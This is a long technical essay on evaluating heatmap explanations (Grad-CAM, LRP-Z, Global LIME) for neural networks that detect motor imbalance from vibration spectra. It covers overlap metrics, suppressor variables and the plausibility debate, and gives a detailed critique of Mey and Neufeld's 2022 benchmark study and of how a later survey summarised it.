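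High accuracy does not prove that the network uses the labelled feature either. If vibrations at one and two times the rotation frequency rise together, two networks could be equally accurate while relying on different frequencies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be both faithful to every model and the same for all of them. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable by leaving the correlated features tied. A label drawn up before training is the same for every network, so if it includes only one of two interchangeable harmonics, it will be wrong for some networks.

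### Scoring the overlap

Let L be the set of labelled parts of the input, h_i the heatmap's score for part i, and M the set of parts that score at least some threshold t. The usual measures are:

Pointing game = share of inputs whose highest-scoring part lies in L

Mass inside the label = Σ_(i in L) h_i / Σ_i h_i

Intersection over union (IoU) = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

True-positive rate = |M ∩ L| / |L|

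False-positive rate = |M outside L| / number of unlabelled parts

Take a spectrum cut into ten bands, of which the engineer has labelled bands 1 and 2, and two heatmaps of it.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Bands 4 and 5 | Bands 6 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 each | 0.2 each |
| Map Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 each | 0 each |

The measures disagree about which map is better.

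| Measure | Map P | Map Q | Better map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss | P |
| Mass inside the label | 43% | 48% | Q |
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Q |
| True-positive rate, threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Q |
| False-positive rate, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | P |
| IoU, threshold 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | P |
| True-positive rate, threshold 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| False-positive rate, threshold 0.25 | 0 | 0.38 | P |

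Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 reverses the ranking by IoU, although neither heatmap changes. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing the results can therefore choose which heatmap ranks higher. The size of the label also affects how much of a heatmap's mass falls inside it. A uniform heatmap puts 20% of its mass inside this label and would put 50% inside a label of five bands.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that need no threshold. The first is the share of the labelled parts that appear among the k highest-ranked parts. With k = 2, map P scores 1 and map Q scores 0.5. The second is earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to shift the heatmap's mass onto the label, so a mark just outside the label adds less to the distance than one far away. This seems fair to a coarse Grad-CAM map but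 may be too lenient for a spectrum, where neighbouring frequencies can have unrelated physical causes.

LRP and LIME also produce negative scores, which the formula for mass does not allow for. The team solves this by ranking parts by absolute value, but that treats evidence against a fault the same as evidence for it.

### Strong features are easy to match

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps mark features because the network learned from them or because they stand out. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. For one set of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut for telling them apart. For a second set, they put it on half of each, so it did not help predict the class. They trained a third set without watermarks. They explained all the networks with five methods,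 including LRP with the epsilon and alpha-beta rules but not Grad-CAM or LIME.

The networks trained on the shortcut learned it. Their AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation of the classes) was 0.92 when the shortcut still worked and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The heatmaps hardly reflected this. In every group, pixels in the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether it had been a shortcut or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%.

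The team then inverted the colour coding so that bright pixels had low values. The watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered under the epsilon rule, but still raised it under the alpha-beta rule. The epsilon result is roughly what one would expect, because that rule is so close to gradient times input.

I would not conclude from this that the heatmaps were unfaithful. A network that has never seen a watermark can still react to one, and the AUROC of the networks trained without them fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark. But someone looking for shortcuts would have learned almost nothing from seeing the watermark highlighted.

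Clark and colleagues warn that labelled features that stand out, such as artificial lesions added to medical scans, may inflate the scores of explanation methods. The same could happen with vibration data when the labelled fault produces one of the strongest peaks in the spectrum. An easy safeguard is to score the raw spectrum as if it were a heatmap. If an explanation method scores no better than the raw spectrum, its score is not evidence that it reveals anything about the network. On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of small images containing T- and L-shaped blocks, simple edge filters, which don't use the network, sometimes beat the explanation methods.

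### Inputs that help without being informative

A label can include everything that is related to the fault and still omit something the network needs. Suppose sensor A on a motor picks up a fault signal of 1 plus 5 units of noise from the machine next door, and sensor B picks up only the noise:

A = 1 + 5 = 6

B = 5

output = A − B = 1

For a healthy motor the signal is −1, so with the same noise A reads 4 and the output is −1. The noise varies between recordings independently of the motor's state, so B alone can't detect the fault. A alone is unreliable because the noise is much larger than the signal, but A and B together give the right answer every time. B is a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the class by itself that a model uses to cancel noise in another input.

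An engineer would label only A. The table shows how some explanations of the faulty recording would score, using absolute values.

| Explanation | Score for A | Score for B | Mass inside the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| LRP-Z, or LIME replacing with zeros | 6 | −5 | 55% |
| A heatmap that marks only A | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The heatmap that leaves out half the calculation gets a perfect score. Discarding negative values, as Grad-CAM's last step does, would also give a perfect score, because it would turn contributions of 6 and −5 into 6 and 0. But if the noise were −5, A would read −4 and B would read −5, so their contributions would be −4 and 5. Discarding the negative value would then leave only B, and the score would drop from 100% to zero even though the fault and the network were the same.

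A suppressor need not come from a separate sensor. Vibration at the rotation frequency gets stronger with speed as well as with imbalance, so a network has to allow for speed. If healthy and faulty motors run over the same range of speeds, a tone that depends only on speed is a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading.

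### What the theory says about suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general version of the two-sensor problem. The inputs are

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂

where z is the class, 1 or −1, and η₁ and η₂ are noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

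w₁ = α and w₂ = −α c s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c s₁/s₂)²)

The suppressor x₂ therefore gets some weight whenever the two noises are correlated. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the weight of x₂ is 2.4 times that of the informative input. Keeping only the top-ranked input would then remove the informative one.

The gradient equals the weights, so it marks the suppressor. LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to the weights, so LIME marks it too. LRP-Z multiplies each weight by its input and does the same unless the suppressor happens to read zero. The paper has no separate analysis of Grad-CAM. It does cover a simple perturbation test, in which removing x₂ raises the classifier's squared error by

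α² c² s₁²

Such a test therefore rewards heatmaps for marking the suppressor, while a comparison with labels penalises them for it.

Some methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. Pattern scores each input by its covariance with the output. In the two-sensor example the output equals the fault signal, which doesn't vary with B, so B scores zero. FIRM (feature importance ranking measure) measures how much the average output changes with the value of a single input, which is also zero for B. Both methods use statistics of the data as well as the network.

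Is zero the right answer for B? If someone unplugs sensor B so that it reads 0, the output jumps from 1 to 6, so the network clearly depends on it. But if the machine next door gets louder and the noise rises from 5 to 7, A reads 8, B reads 7 and the output is still 1. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They propose that explanations should have the statistical association property:

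if a method marks x_j as important, then x_j is statistically related to the class y

Marking B is an error under this rule, but leaving it out is an error under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. I think both are reasonable because they are useful for different purposes. A developer who wants to know which sensors can safely be removed needs to see B marked. A technician looking for signs of the fault doesn't, and might waste time inspecting the neighbouring machine if B is marked.

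The group's more recent work has looked for ways round the problem. *cc-Shapley* (2026), by Martin and Haufe, connects suppressors to collider bias. A's reading depends on both the fault and the noise, which are unrelated but become related once A is known. If A reads 6, for example, a reading of 5 from B means that the signal is 1. Martin and Haufe argue that measuring importance therefore requires knowing how the inputs cause one another, which can't be learned from the network alone.

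A possibly easier fix is to remove correlations from the data before training. In their whitening paper, Clark and colleagues tested five ways of doing this with 16 explanation methods on XAI-TRIS. Agreement with the labels improved in many cases but not consistently across methods. In the theoretical problem with two inputs, only partial regression, which replaces each input with the part that the other inputs cannot predict, stopped the best classifier from using the suppressor. On the images, partial regression was one of the least effective of the five.

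PatternLocal, introduced by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, instead corrects the explanation afterwards. It takes the linear model that LIME or a similar method fits around one input and converts that model's weights as Pattern does. After extensive tuning on XAI-TRIS, it marked fewer unlabelled parts than the other methods tested. The tuning used labels that an engineer with a real machine would usually not have.

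This shows that suppressors can spoil a comparison with labels, but not how often they do. The closed-form results are for a linear classifier with two inputs, and Wilming and colleagues accept that real suppressors will rarely be completely unrelated to the class.

### The dispute over plausibility

Critics object to human labels even when there are no suppressors. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the prior knowledge behind a label is independent of the model, so agreement with the label can't show how the model works internally. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation should work for wrong outputs as well as right ones. If a network reports an imbalance on a balanced shaft, the explanation needs to show what the network reacted to, but an engineer's label for imbalance only marks where that fault would appear.

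Haufe and colleagues note that experts can accept a wrong explanation, or reject a correct one because the network has found a pattern nobody knew about.

Jin and colleagues make the most sustained case against plausibility. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there whether or not the astronomer expected it. A plausibility score depends on both the network and the method. If retraining the network raises the score, the network may have improved, but the method has not changed. Choosing the highest-scoring method for a fixed network is likely to make the heatmaps look more convincing for wrong outputs too.

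This matters because people tend to accept an output when its explanation looks right, and Jin and colleagues present data from 35 neurosurgeons in support of this. They also prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the network is correct, a person and a network working together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. A simplified case shows why. Suppose an engineer accepts a fraction q of the network's outputs and otherwise relies on their own judgement, and that neither party's accuracy depends on which outputs the engineer accepts. The team's accuracy is

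q × (network's accuracy) + (1 − q) × (engineer's accuracy)

If the network is right 90% of the time, the engineer is right 80% of the time and q = 0.7, the combined accuracy is 87%, which is lower than the 90% the engineer would get by accepting every network decision. Explanations help only if they look less plausible when the network is wrong. In earlier work on 16 explanation methods for brain scans, Jin and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the network's decision.

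Other researchers want to keep plausibility as a criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) calls it a prerequisite for understanding them. Jin and colleagues answer with the example of a heatmap that marks the flower in a picture of a bee. The heatmap is puzzling on its own, but anyone can understand it with a caption saying that the network relied on the flower, even though the caption makes it no more plausible. The example seems to me to refute the claim that plausibility is a prerequisite, but not the weaker claim that it helps. Neither claim implies that plausibility is evidence of faithfulness. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained to resist noise give more plausible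 heatmaps, but not generally more faithful ones.

The best defence of labelled features applies only to tests in which the experimenters control the data. If the task is simple, the network is almost perfect and there are no other cues, the network must be using the labelled feature, so the label is more than an opinion about what it should use. Even Haufe and colleagues, who consider expert labels insufficient, recommend tests on data designed this way. They say such tests can expose a method's failures but can't fully validate it, since no benchmark covers every real situation.

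### When the inference is valid

How strict do the controls have to be? Let L stand for the labelled inputs, U for all the others and Y for the class. The data must satisfy two conditions:

p(Y | U) = p(Y)

p(Y | L, U) = p(Y | L)

The first equation rules out alternative cues, because the unlabelled inputs alone carry no information about the class. The second rules out suppressors, because the unlabelled inputs add no information about the class once L is known. Sensor B satisfies the first and violates the second, so checking each unlabelled input separately against the class is not enough to rule out suppressors.

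Experimenters can satisfy both conditions by generating U at random, independently of the class and of L. Because L includes any noise in the labelled area, that noise must also be independent of the noise elsewhere. XAI-TRIS has one version with independent noise in every pixel and another with smoothed noise. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels around a shape can help to cancel the noise inside it, which makes them suppressors.

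These conditions concern the data. The network must also ignore U:

f(L, U) = f(L, U′)

for any other values U′ that the unlabelled inputs might take. A perfect classifier would have no reason to use U, but a trained one might have picked up accidental patterns. Experimenters can check by exchanging U between recordings and seeing whether the output changes. U has to vary for this to work. If a resonance has the same strength in every recording, exchanging it does nothing, yet LRP-Z can still give it a high score because it measures the resonance against zero.

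High accuracy helps to establish that the network uses L. Suppose that both classes are equally common, that U carries no information about them, and that the network guesses on a random fraction g of the inputs without using L. It will get half of those right, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − g/2

At 99% accuracy, the network can be guessing on at most 2% of the inputs. At 80%, it could be guessing on 40%, and a heatmap that missed the label on those inputs might still be faithful. But high accuracy doesn't mean that the network uses every part of L. If the label covers three harmonics and any one of them would be enough, a faithful heatmap may mark only one. The fair measure in that case is the share of heatmap mass inside the label, since IoU and the true-positive rate would penalise the heatmap for omitting harmonics that the network didn't use.

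If the data and the network meet all these conditions, a mark outside the label is an error by the method, at least if the heatmap is meant to show what affects the output. How much a match proves depends on how often an unfaithful method would also match. Suppose a faithful method would match the label 90% of the time, and an unfaithful one that simply marks strong peaks would match it 80% of the time. After a match, someone who initially considered the two equally likely should be only 53% confident that the method is faithful. Experimenters can make the test more informative by adding decoys, which are equally strong tones that appear just as often in healthy as in faulty recordings. If the faithful method still matches 90% of the time but the unfaithful one now matches only 10% of the time, a match justifies 90% confidence.

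That confidence applies to the network and data in the test. Jin and colleagues compared the same methods on two networks with different tasks and concluded that a high plausibility score on one may not carry over to the other. In a working plant, the background is not randomly generated, and an engineer can rarely rule out every other cue.

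## The 2022 vibration study that compared the three methods

A comparison with labelled features is most conclusive when the experimenters control the data and know what separates the classes. Mey and Neufeld created artificial vibration signals with a known difference between the classes, trained CNNs on them, and compared the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, LRP-Z and Global LIME with that difference. They then applied the three methods to the motor with the off-centre weight. In their July 2022 preprint, they judged the heatmaps only by eye, but they added numerical scores in the version published in *Sensors* that November.

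### The artificial signals

Each signal is the sum of three sine waves. The main one is a chirp, a sine whose frequency rises steadily, like the vibration of a motor running up to speed. Mey and Neufeld left the chirp unchanged in the "normal" class and clipped it at an amplitude of 0.7 in the "cut-off" class, which flattens its peaks. The other two waves are tones at constant frequencies above that of the chirp, and they are the same in both classes. Neufeld (2024) gives their frequencies as 60 and 80 Hz in *Supporting Experts in Detecting and Interpreting Anomalies in Time Series*, a doctoral dissertation that covers the study again. On a frequency-RPM map, the chirp forms a sloping line, as an imbalance would, and the tones form lines parallel to the speed axis, as resonances would.

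Clipping adds harmonics of the chirp. It isn't clear from the article whether Mey and Neufeld clipped both the peaks and the troughs, and Neufeld mentions only a cut at −0.7. The table gives the strength of the first few components for one-sided and two-sided clipping, calculated for a sine of amplitude 1.

| Chirp | Fundamental | Second harmonic | Third harmonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
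| Clipped at −0.7 only | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Clipped at −0.7 and 0.7 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.11 |

The harmonics are weak, which is a good feature of the design. The chirp and the two tones stand out clearly in the spectrum, so a method that simply marks strong vibrations would mark them before the harmonics.

Clipping also weakens the fundamental, by 9% or 19%. On a linear scale this is the largest difference in the table, slightly larger than the second harmonic in one case and nearly twice the third harmonic in the other. Mey and Neufeld therefore say the normal class can be recognised by both its stronger fundamental and its lack of harmonics. The network could use any of several cues, and any one of them might be enough.

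### The networks

Mey and Neufeld trained two networks with the same sequence of layers, one on ordinary spectra and the other on order spectra. They held back 20% of the artificial data for testing and used another 16% to pick the best version of each network during training. Both networks classified every test signal correctly.

Label smoothing trains the network on targets of 0.05 and 0.95 to keep Grad-CAM's gradients from vanishing. This changes the network as well as the explanation, so an engineer can't use it to explain a detector already in service without retraining it. Taking the gradient before softmax is better in that case.

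Each network takes a single spectrum, recorded at one speed, as input rather than a whole map. According to Neufeld, the team ran Grad-CAM and LRP-Z on one spectrum at a time. The heatmaps in the article stack these results, so a sloping line combines many separate explanations in which the highlighted part of the spectrum moved with the speed. This is a stronger result than it looks because the methods do not force neighbouring rows to agree.

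### How Global LIME works

Ordinary LIME makes many altered copies of each input that it explains, which takes a long time on a large data set. Global LIME alters all the recordings of one class together. It cuts the spectrum into bands, picks some of them at random, and fills these bands with data from the same bands of the opposite class. It then measures how many of the altered recordings the network still classifies correctly. Ridge regression fits a linear model to the results:

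A(u) ≈ c_0 + Σ_s c_s u_s

Here u_s is 1 if band s keeps its own data and 0 if it holds data from the other class, and A(u) is the network's accuracy on the altered recordings. The coefficient c_s is the band's score. A high score means that swapping the band greatly reduces accuracy.

Because the result depends heavily on the number of bands and the number of features in the linear model, Mey and Neufeld averaged the maps from several values of each:

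final map = (1/IJ) Σ_i Σ_j map(n_i, m_j)

where n_i is one of I numbers of bands and m_j is one of J numbers of features.

Accuracy can miss a band's effect on the network. Suppose that swapping a band lowers the network's confidence in "cut-off" from 95% to 60% on every recording. The network responds to the band, but its label doesn't change, so accuracy stays at 100% and this swap adds nothing to the band's score. The band can still earn a score from copies in which other bands are swapped too, because the network is then closer to changing its label.

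Global LIME also produces one map for a whole class. A developer can use it to see which frequencies the network generally depends on, but an operator can't use it to find out why a particular alarm went off. Neufeld, who renames the method Spectral LIME, reports that Grad-CAM and LRP were several orders of magnitude faster. Mey and Neufeld consider Global LIME impractical for near-real-time monitoring.

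Fixed bands work poorly for frequencies that change with speed. On the motor rig, order 1 ranges from 10.5 to 38.8 Hz and order 2 from 21 to 77.7 Hz. A band around 30 Hz contains order 1 at 1,800 RPM and order 2 at 900 RPM, so its score can't be attributed to either order. Order spectra avoid this because each order stays in its own band.

### Which parts each method marked

On the artificial data, the results were similar for the ordinary spectra and the order spectra.

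| Method | Heatmap for "cut-off" | Heatmap for "normal" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | Harmonics, without the constant tones | Large areas with no apparent difference between the classes, without the constant tones |
| LRP-Z | More of the harmonics than Grad-CAM, but also the constant tones | Fundamental and constant tones |
| Global LIME | Broad band just above the fundamental | The same band |

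Grad-CAM did well on the cut-off class, marking what the clipping had added and leaving out the decoys. Neufeld adds that it left a wide margin on either side of the decoys, which is consistent with a coarse method.

Grad-CAM's map for the normal class is harder to judge. Mey and Neufeld expected marks on the fundamental but found them in places that seemed to carry no information, especially at frequencies above the two tones. Some of these marks could be right, because the lack of harmonics is part of what makes a signal normal. A filter in the network might respond wherever the spectrum is flat. Since Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, it would then mark every flat stretch, including those the later layers ignore. HiResCAM could help test this guess, although its guarantee doesn't extend to this network.

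LRP-Z marked everything loud as relevant, as gradient times input would, and Mey and Neufeld concluded that its maps revealed nothing more about how the network worked. This is the study's clearest negative result, at least for an engineer who wants to know what separates the classes. It doesn't show that LRP-Z miscalculated, because the loud tones may well have contributed equally to the network's score in both classes.

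Global LIME marked the same band for both classes. In the published article, Mey and Neufeld say that the map for the normal class should mark the lowest part of the spectrum, including the fundamental. On the order map, global LIME did not mark the fundamental at all. The preprint includes a defence that the published article omits: a network with only two classes can tell them apart by whether the harmonics are present. In that case the same band matters for both classes, and a map that omits the fundamental is correct. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the network not having used the fundamental, which nobody checked.

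### How the study scored the heatmaps

For the numerical comparison, Mey and Neufeld sorted the pixels of each map into overlapping groups:

- Relevant pixels are those where the absolute difference between the two classes' spectra is in the top 80%.
- Irrelevant pixels have a value above 0.1 in the normal class and are not relevant.
- Highlighted pixels are those where the heatmap's intensity is in the top 80%.

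Their true-positive rate is the usual one, the share of the relevant pixels that are highlighted. Their false-positive rate counts only the irrelevant pixels:

False-positive rate = irrelevant pixels that are highlighted / all irrelevant pixels

They also calculated the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the heatmap and the values of the relevant pixels. The article presents all the scores as bar charts, and its text describes only how they rank. Global LIME and LRP-Z had higher true-positive rates than Grad-CAM. LRP-Z had a high false-positive rate, while the rates for Grad-CAM and Global LIME were almost zero. Grad-CAM's correlation was negative for the normal class.

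Grad-CAM had almost no false positives, even though it marked large areas without useful information, because a pixel counts as irrelevant only if it contains a signal in the normal class. Most of the irrelevant pixels therefore belong to the constant tones. Empty pixels where the classes don't differ are neither relevant nor irrelevant, so a heatmap can cover them without penalty.

A made-up map of 100 pixels shows how much this matters. Ten pixels are relevant, ten belong to the tones and 80 are empty. The last two columns compare the study's false-positive rate with the usual rate, whose denominator is all 90 pixels outside the label.

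| Heatmap | Relevant pixels marked | Tone pixels marked | Empty pixels marked | True-positive rate | False-positive rate, study's definition | False-positive rate, usual definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids the tones but marks empty areas | 6 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 0% | 44% |
| Marks everything loud | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Marks one broad band | 10 | 0 | 25 | 100% | 0% | 28% |

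These three heatmaps imitate Grad-CAM, LRP-Z and Global LIME. Under the study's definition of the false-positive rate, they rank in the order that Mey and Neufeld reported. Under the usual definition, the heatmap that marks everything loud has the lowest rate of the three. Both definitions are valid, but the study's measures whether a method marks the decoys, while the usual one measures how much of the map an engineer would have to search needlessly. The study's definition also favours coarse maps, including those of Global LIME.

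Neufeld's dissertation gives the condition for irrelevant pixels as below 0.1 instead of above 0.1, which is probably a misprint. If irrelevant pixels were those below 0.1, LRP-Z should have had few false positives and Grad-CAM many, but both texts report the opposite.

"Top 80%" is also ambiguous. If it means four-fifths of all pixels, the relevant and highlighted pixels each cover 80% of the map and must overlap on at least 60% of it, so even the worst possible heatmap would have a true-positive rate of 75%. If it means pixels above the 80th percentile, or pixels with at least 20% of the maximum value, the groups would usually be much smaller and the scores would be more informative. Mey and Neufeld published their code, so anyone reusing the scores can check which meaning applies.

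### Why the test favours Global LIME

Global LIME is likely to agree with the labels for reasons that have little to do with the network, because the labels come from the difference between the two classes and Global LIME works by exchanging data between them.

Consider a linear network with weights w_i. Replacing band s of a cut-off recording with normal data changes its score by

Σ_(i in s) w_i (x_i,normal − x_i,cut-off)

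while the label for pixel i depends on

|x_i,normal − x_i,cut-off|

The same difference appears in both. If a band is identical in the two classes, swapping it leaves the recording unchanged, so the output of any network, even an untrained one, stays the same. Global LIME was therefore bound to score the constant tones at about zero wherever no harmonic shared their band, and its low false-positive rate is not evidence that it reveals anything about the network.

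The zero is still correct as an explanation of how the network tells the classes apart, because a tone that is the same in every recording can't be the reason. LRP-Z instead measures each input against silence, and the study has no labels for judging that comparison.

The true-positive rate is more informative about Global LIME, because a band that differs between the classes gets a high score only if swapping it changes the network's decisions. A broad mark can still raise this rate, since it can cover several harmonics when only one of them affects the output.

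The same problem affects the comparison between ways of filling the removed bands. In their appendix, Mey and Neufeld also tried the mean of the band, the mean of all the data from the class, and random noise with the range of either. Neufeld reports that some of these versions marked the constant tones, that one marked high orders where the classes didn't visibly differ, and that the maps for the two classes were less consistent with each other. These replacements may produce spectra unlike the training data, as the dissertation suggests. But replacing a tone with its mean or with noise also tests how the network responds when the tone changes. A network may respond to that change even if the tone never helped it separate the classes.

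The test would have been fairer if the strength of the tones had varied at random between recordings, independently of the class. A swap would then have altered the tones as well, and Global LIME would have had to show that the network ignores them.

### One harmonic may be enough

Mey and Neufeld assumed that their networks represented the task perfectly because the task was so simple, and they used this assumption to draw conclusions about the explanation methods. The test accuracy of 100% supports the assumption only in part, since a network can classify every test example correctly without using every difference between the classes.

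Suppose a network uses only the third harmonic, and the label covers the fundamental and three harmonics with the same number of pixels each. A perfectly faithful heatmap would mark a quarter of the label, for a true-positive rate of 25%. A heatmap that marked every visible line would score 100%. Grad-CAM's lower true-positive rate could therefore mean that it missed lines the network used, or that the network used fewer lines than the label covers.

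Synthetic data make this easy to test. One could remove the harmonics one at a time, restore the fundamental to its original strength, and record when the network starts making mistakes. The labels could then be limited to the parts the network needs. Without such a check, the study measures how well each method finds the differences between the classes more than how well it describes the networks.

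The study is sound as an assessment of plausibility, which is how Mey and Neufeld present it. The labels come from how they made the signals rather than from an engineer's opinion, and the data are public enough for others to repeat the comparison. Benchmarks of this kind are still rare. In 2026 Tang and colleagues listed inadequate benchmarks among the obstacles to explainable fault diagnosis in industry.

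### The effect of display settings

Before plotting the heatmaps, Mey and Neufeld rescaled all values to between 0 and 1, dropped negative values for Grad-CAM and LRP-Z, and cut off the highest and lowest values at chosen quantiles. These steps make faint patterns visible but also affect which method looks best.

Cutting off high values can make unequal scores look equal. If the colour scale stops at 0.2, a harmonic with a score of 0.2 and a tone with a score of 1 have the same colour. A logarithmic scale has a similar effect. On a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1, a score of 0.01 appears halfway up, whereas on a linear scale it would be almost invisible.

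In the preprint, the team used a logarithmic scale for LRP-Z and linear scales for the other two methods. They noted that the logarithmic scale might be why LRP-Z seemed to mark the constant tones. For the published article they switched to linear scales throughout, and LRP-Z still marked the tones. The scale therefore can't have been the whole explanation, and LRP-Z's marking of the tones is one of the study's better-supported findings.

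Dropping negative values is harder to defend for LRP-Z, because a negative score is evidence against the class. If a tone has a positive score for one class and a negative score for the other, showing only positive values hides the contrast. Mey and Neufeld acknowledge that the maps depend on scaling, thresholds and quantiles.

### Results on the real motor

The network trained on ordinary spectra classified 99.66% of the motor's test recordings correctly, and the one trained on order spectra 98.49%. Both results are higher than the previous best on these data, 98.2%. Neufeld's dissertation and a table in the preprint instead give 97.6% for the order spectra. The dissertation also reports 87.7% for a network trained on the raw signal.

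This part of the study has no labels. On physical grounds, an imbalance should appear at order 1, but nobody knows everything that differed between the recordings. Neufeld notes that the team could only compare the heatmaps by eye, with each other and with the input, and suggests a study with hardware experts as future work.

| Method | Ordinary spectra | Order spectra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | For imbalance, strong marks on the lower orders and on many higher ones, with little emphasis on resonances | Low contrast, with some emphasis on the orders |
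| LRP-Z | Mainly resonances for both classes | For imbalance, clear marks on orders 1 and 2, but no part of the map clearly unimportant |
| Global LIME | Below 500 Hz and around 2,000 Hz, with weaker bands near 800, 1,200 and 1,600 Hz | Mostly below order 10, with further bands at 14, 17 and about 24 |

On ordinary spectra, Grad-CAM produces the explanation an engineer would hope for, while LRP-Z produces nearly the opposite explanation of the same network. The artificial data give some reason to distrust LRP-Z here, since it also marked constant tones that didn't separate the classes. But a resonance in a real machine differs from those tones because an imbalance can excite it. Neufeld suggests that the frequencies below 500 Hz may matter to the network for this reason.

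Switching to order spectra improved LRP-Z's map and made Grad-CAM's less informative. These changes can't be attributed to the methods alone, because the two columns of the table describe different networks with different inputs. The order spectra stop at order 25, which is about 262 Hz at the rig's lowest speed and 971 Hz at its highest. They therefore exclude the resonances near 1,200 and 1,600 Hz, and include 800 Hz only above 1,920 RPM. LRP-Z's map may have improved simply because there were fewer loud resonances to mark.

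The marks around 2,000 Hz deserve more attention than they received. They lie at the top of the sensors' measurable range, at the 51st order or higher, far from where an imbalance would be expected to appear. Yet Global LIME gave this region high importance, Grad-CAM marked the upper edge of the spectrum for the balanced motor, and Neufeld reports that all three methods highlighted the highest frequencies. Because Global LIME measures how a swap changes the network's accuracy, its result is fairly direct evidence that the network depended on something in this region.

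It could be a real effect of the imbalance, or a property of the recordings that happened to differ between the classes. According to Neufeld, the team that made the recordings took the whole system apart and rebuilt it before the test recordings, so whatever the network used was still present afterwards. The network for order spectra never received these frequencies and was slightly less accurate, which fits the idea that they carry useful information but doesn't prove it. A next step would be to retrain the network without the frequencies above 1,900 Hz and see whether its accuracy falls.

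Mey and Neufeld make a related suggestion, to keep high scores only for features whose removal lowers accuracy. They were struck by how much of the input all the methods marked, since an imbalance usually produces a very large peak at the rotation frequency. They did not test whether a network could work without the parts that Global LIME scored at zero.

The descriptions of the motor heatmaps are somewhat inconsistent. For the balanced motor, the article first mentions a faint mark on the fundamental in Grad-CAM's map, then says that the map marks only a small area at the upper edge. For the order spectra, Neufeld describes a strong strip near order 12 in Grad-CAM's map. The article does not mention this strip, and the other two methods did not reproduce it. The accuracy figures also differ, so the dissertation may show a different training run. If so, Grad-CAM's map changed noticeably between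 two networks trained on the same data. Otherwise, the two texts describe the same map quite differently. Either would be a reason not to rely on judgements made by eye.

### How a later survey described the results

Mey and Neufeld set three conditions for a good heatmap: it should mark the features that distinguish the classes, leave out those that don't, and explain individual recordings. They concluded that each method only partly met these conditions. They also described Grad-CAM and LRP-Z as complementary and suggested combining them. Multiplying the two maps, for instance, would keep only what is marked in both. For the cut-off class, this should leave the harmonics, since Grad-CAM left out the tones and LRP-Z has nothing to mark in empty areas. For the normal class, it might leave very little.

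Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) give a different impression of the study in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, a survey of 102 articles on explaining systems that predict or detect machine faults, which cites Mey and Neufeld's *Sensors* article as reference 44. They report that Grad-CAM highlighted the important features that the researchers had labelled before training, while LRP highlighted features that didn't distinguish the classes and LIME highlighted unimportant ones. They add that this could point to an advantage for model-specific methods, which use a network's internal structure, over model-agnostic ones, which work with any model.

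The statement about LRP is accurate. The statement about Grad-CAM is true of the cut-off class, but it leaves out the normal class, where Grad-CAM marked areas without apparent information and correlated negatively with the labels. It also leaves out Grad-CAM's lower true-positive rate. The phrase "labelled before training" could also mislead. Mey and Neufeld decided in advance how the classes would differ, but they calculated the relevant pixels from the spectra, and the motor data had no labels.

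The statement about LIME is the most misleading. For the order spectra, Mey and Neufeld write that Global LIME "correctly distinguishes between relevant and non-relevant features", and it had almost no false positives on the artificial data. Cummins and colleagues may have been thinking of how broadly it marked features, or of the versions in the appendix that filled the bands with means or noise. Neither would justify ranking Global LIME below Grad-CAM on this evidence. If anything, the published scores put Global LIME ahead, although the test's design favoured it.

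The suggested advantage for model-specific methods doesn't follow either. Cummins and colleagues classify LRP as model-agnostic because another team had applied it to nearest-neighbour models and random forests as well as CNNs. But LRP passes relevance backwards through a model's layers and weights, and Mey and Neufeld treat it, like Grad-CAM, as a method for neural networks. If LRP counts as model-specific, one of the two model-specific methods avoided the decoys and the other did not, while LIME, the only model-agnostic method, also avoided them.

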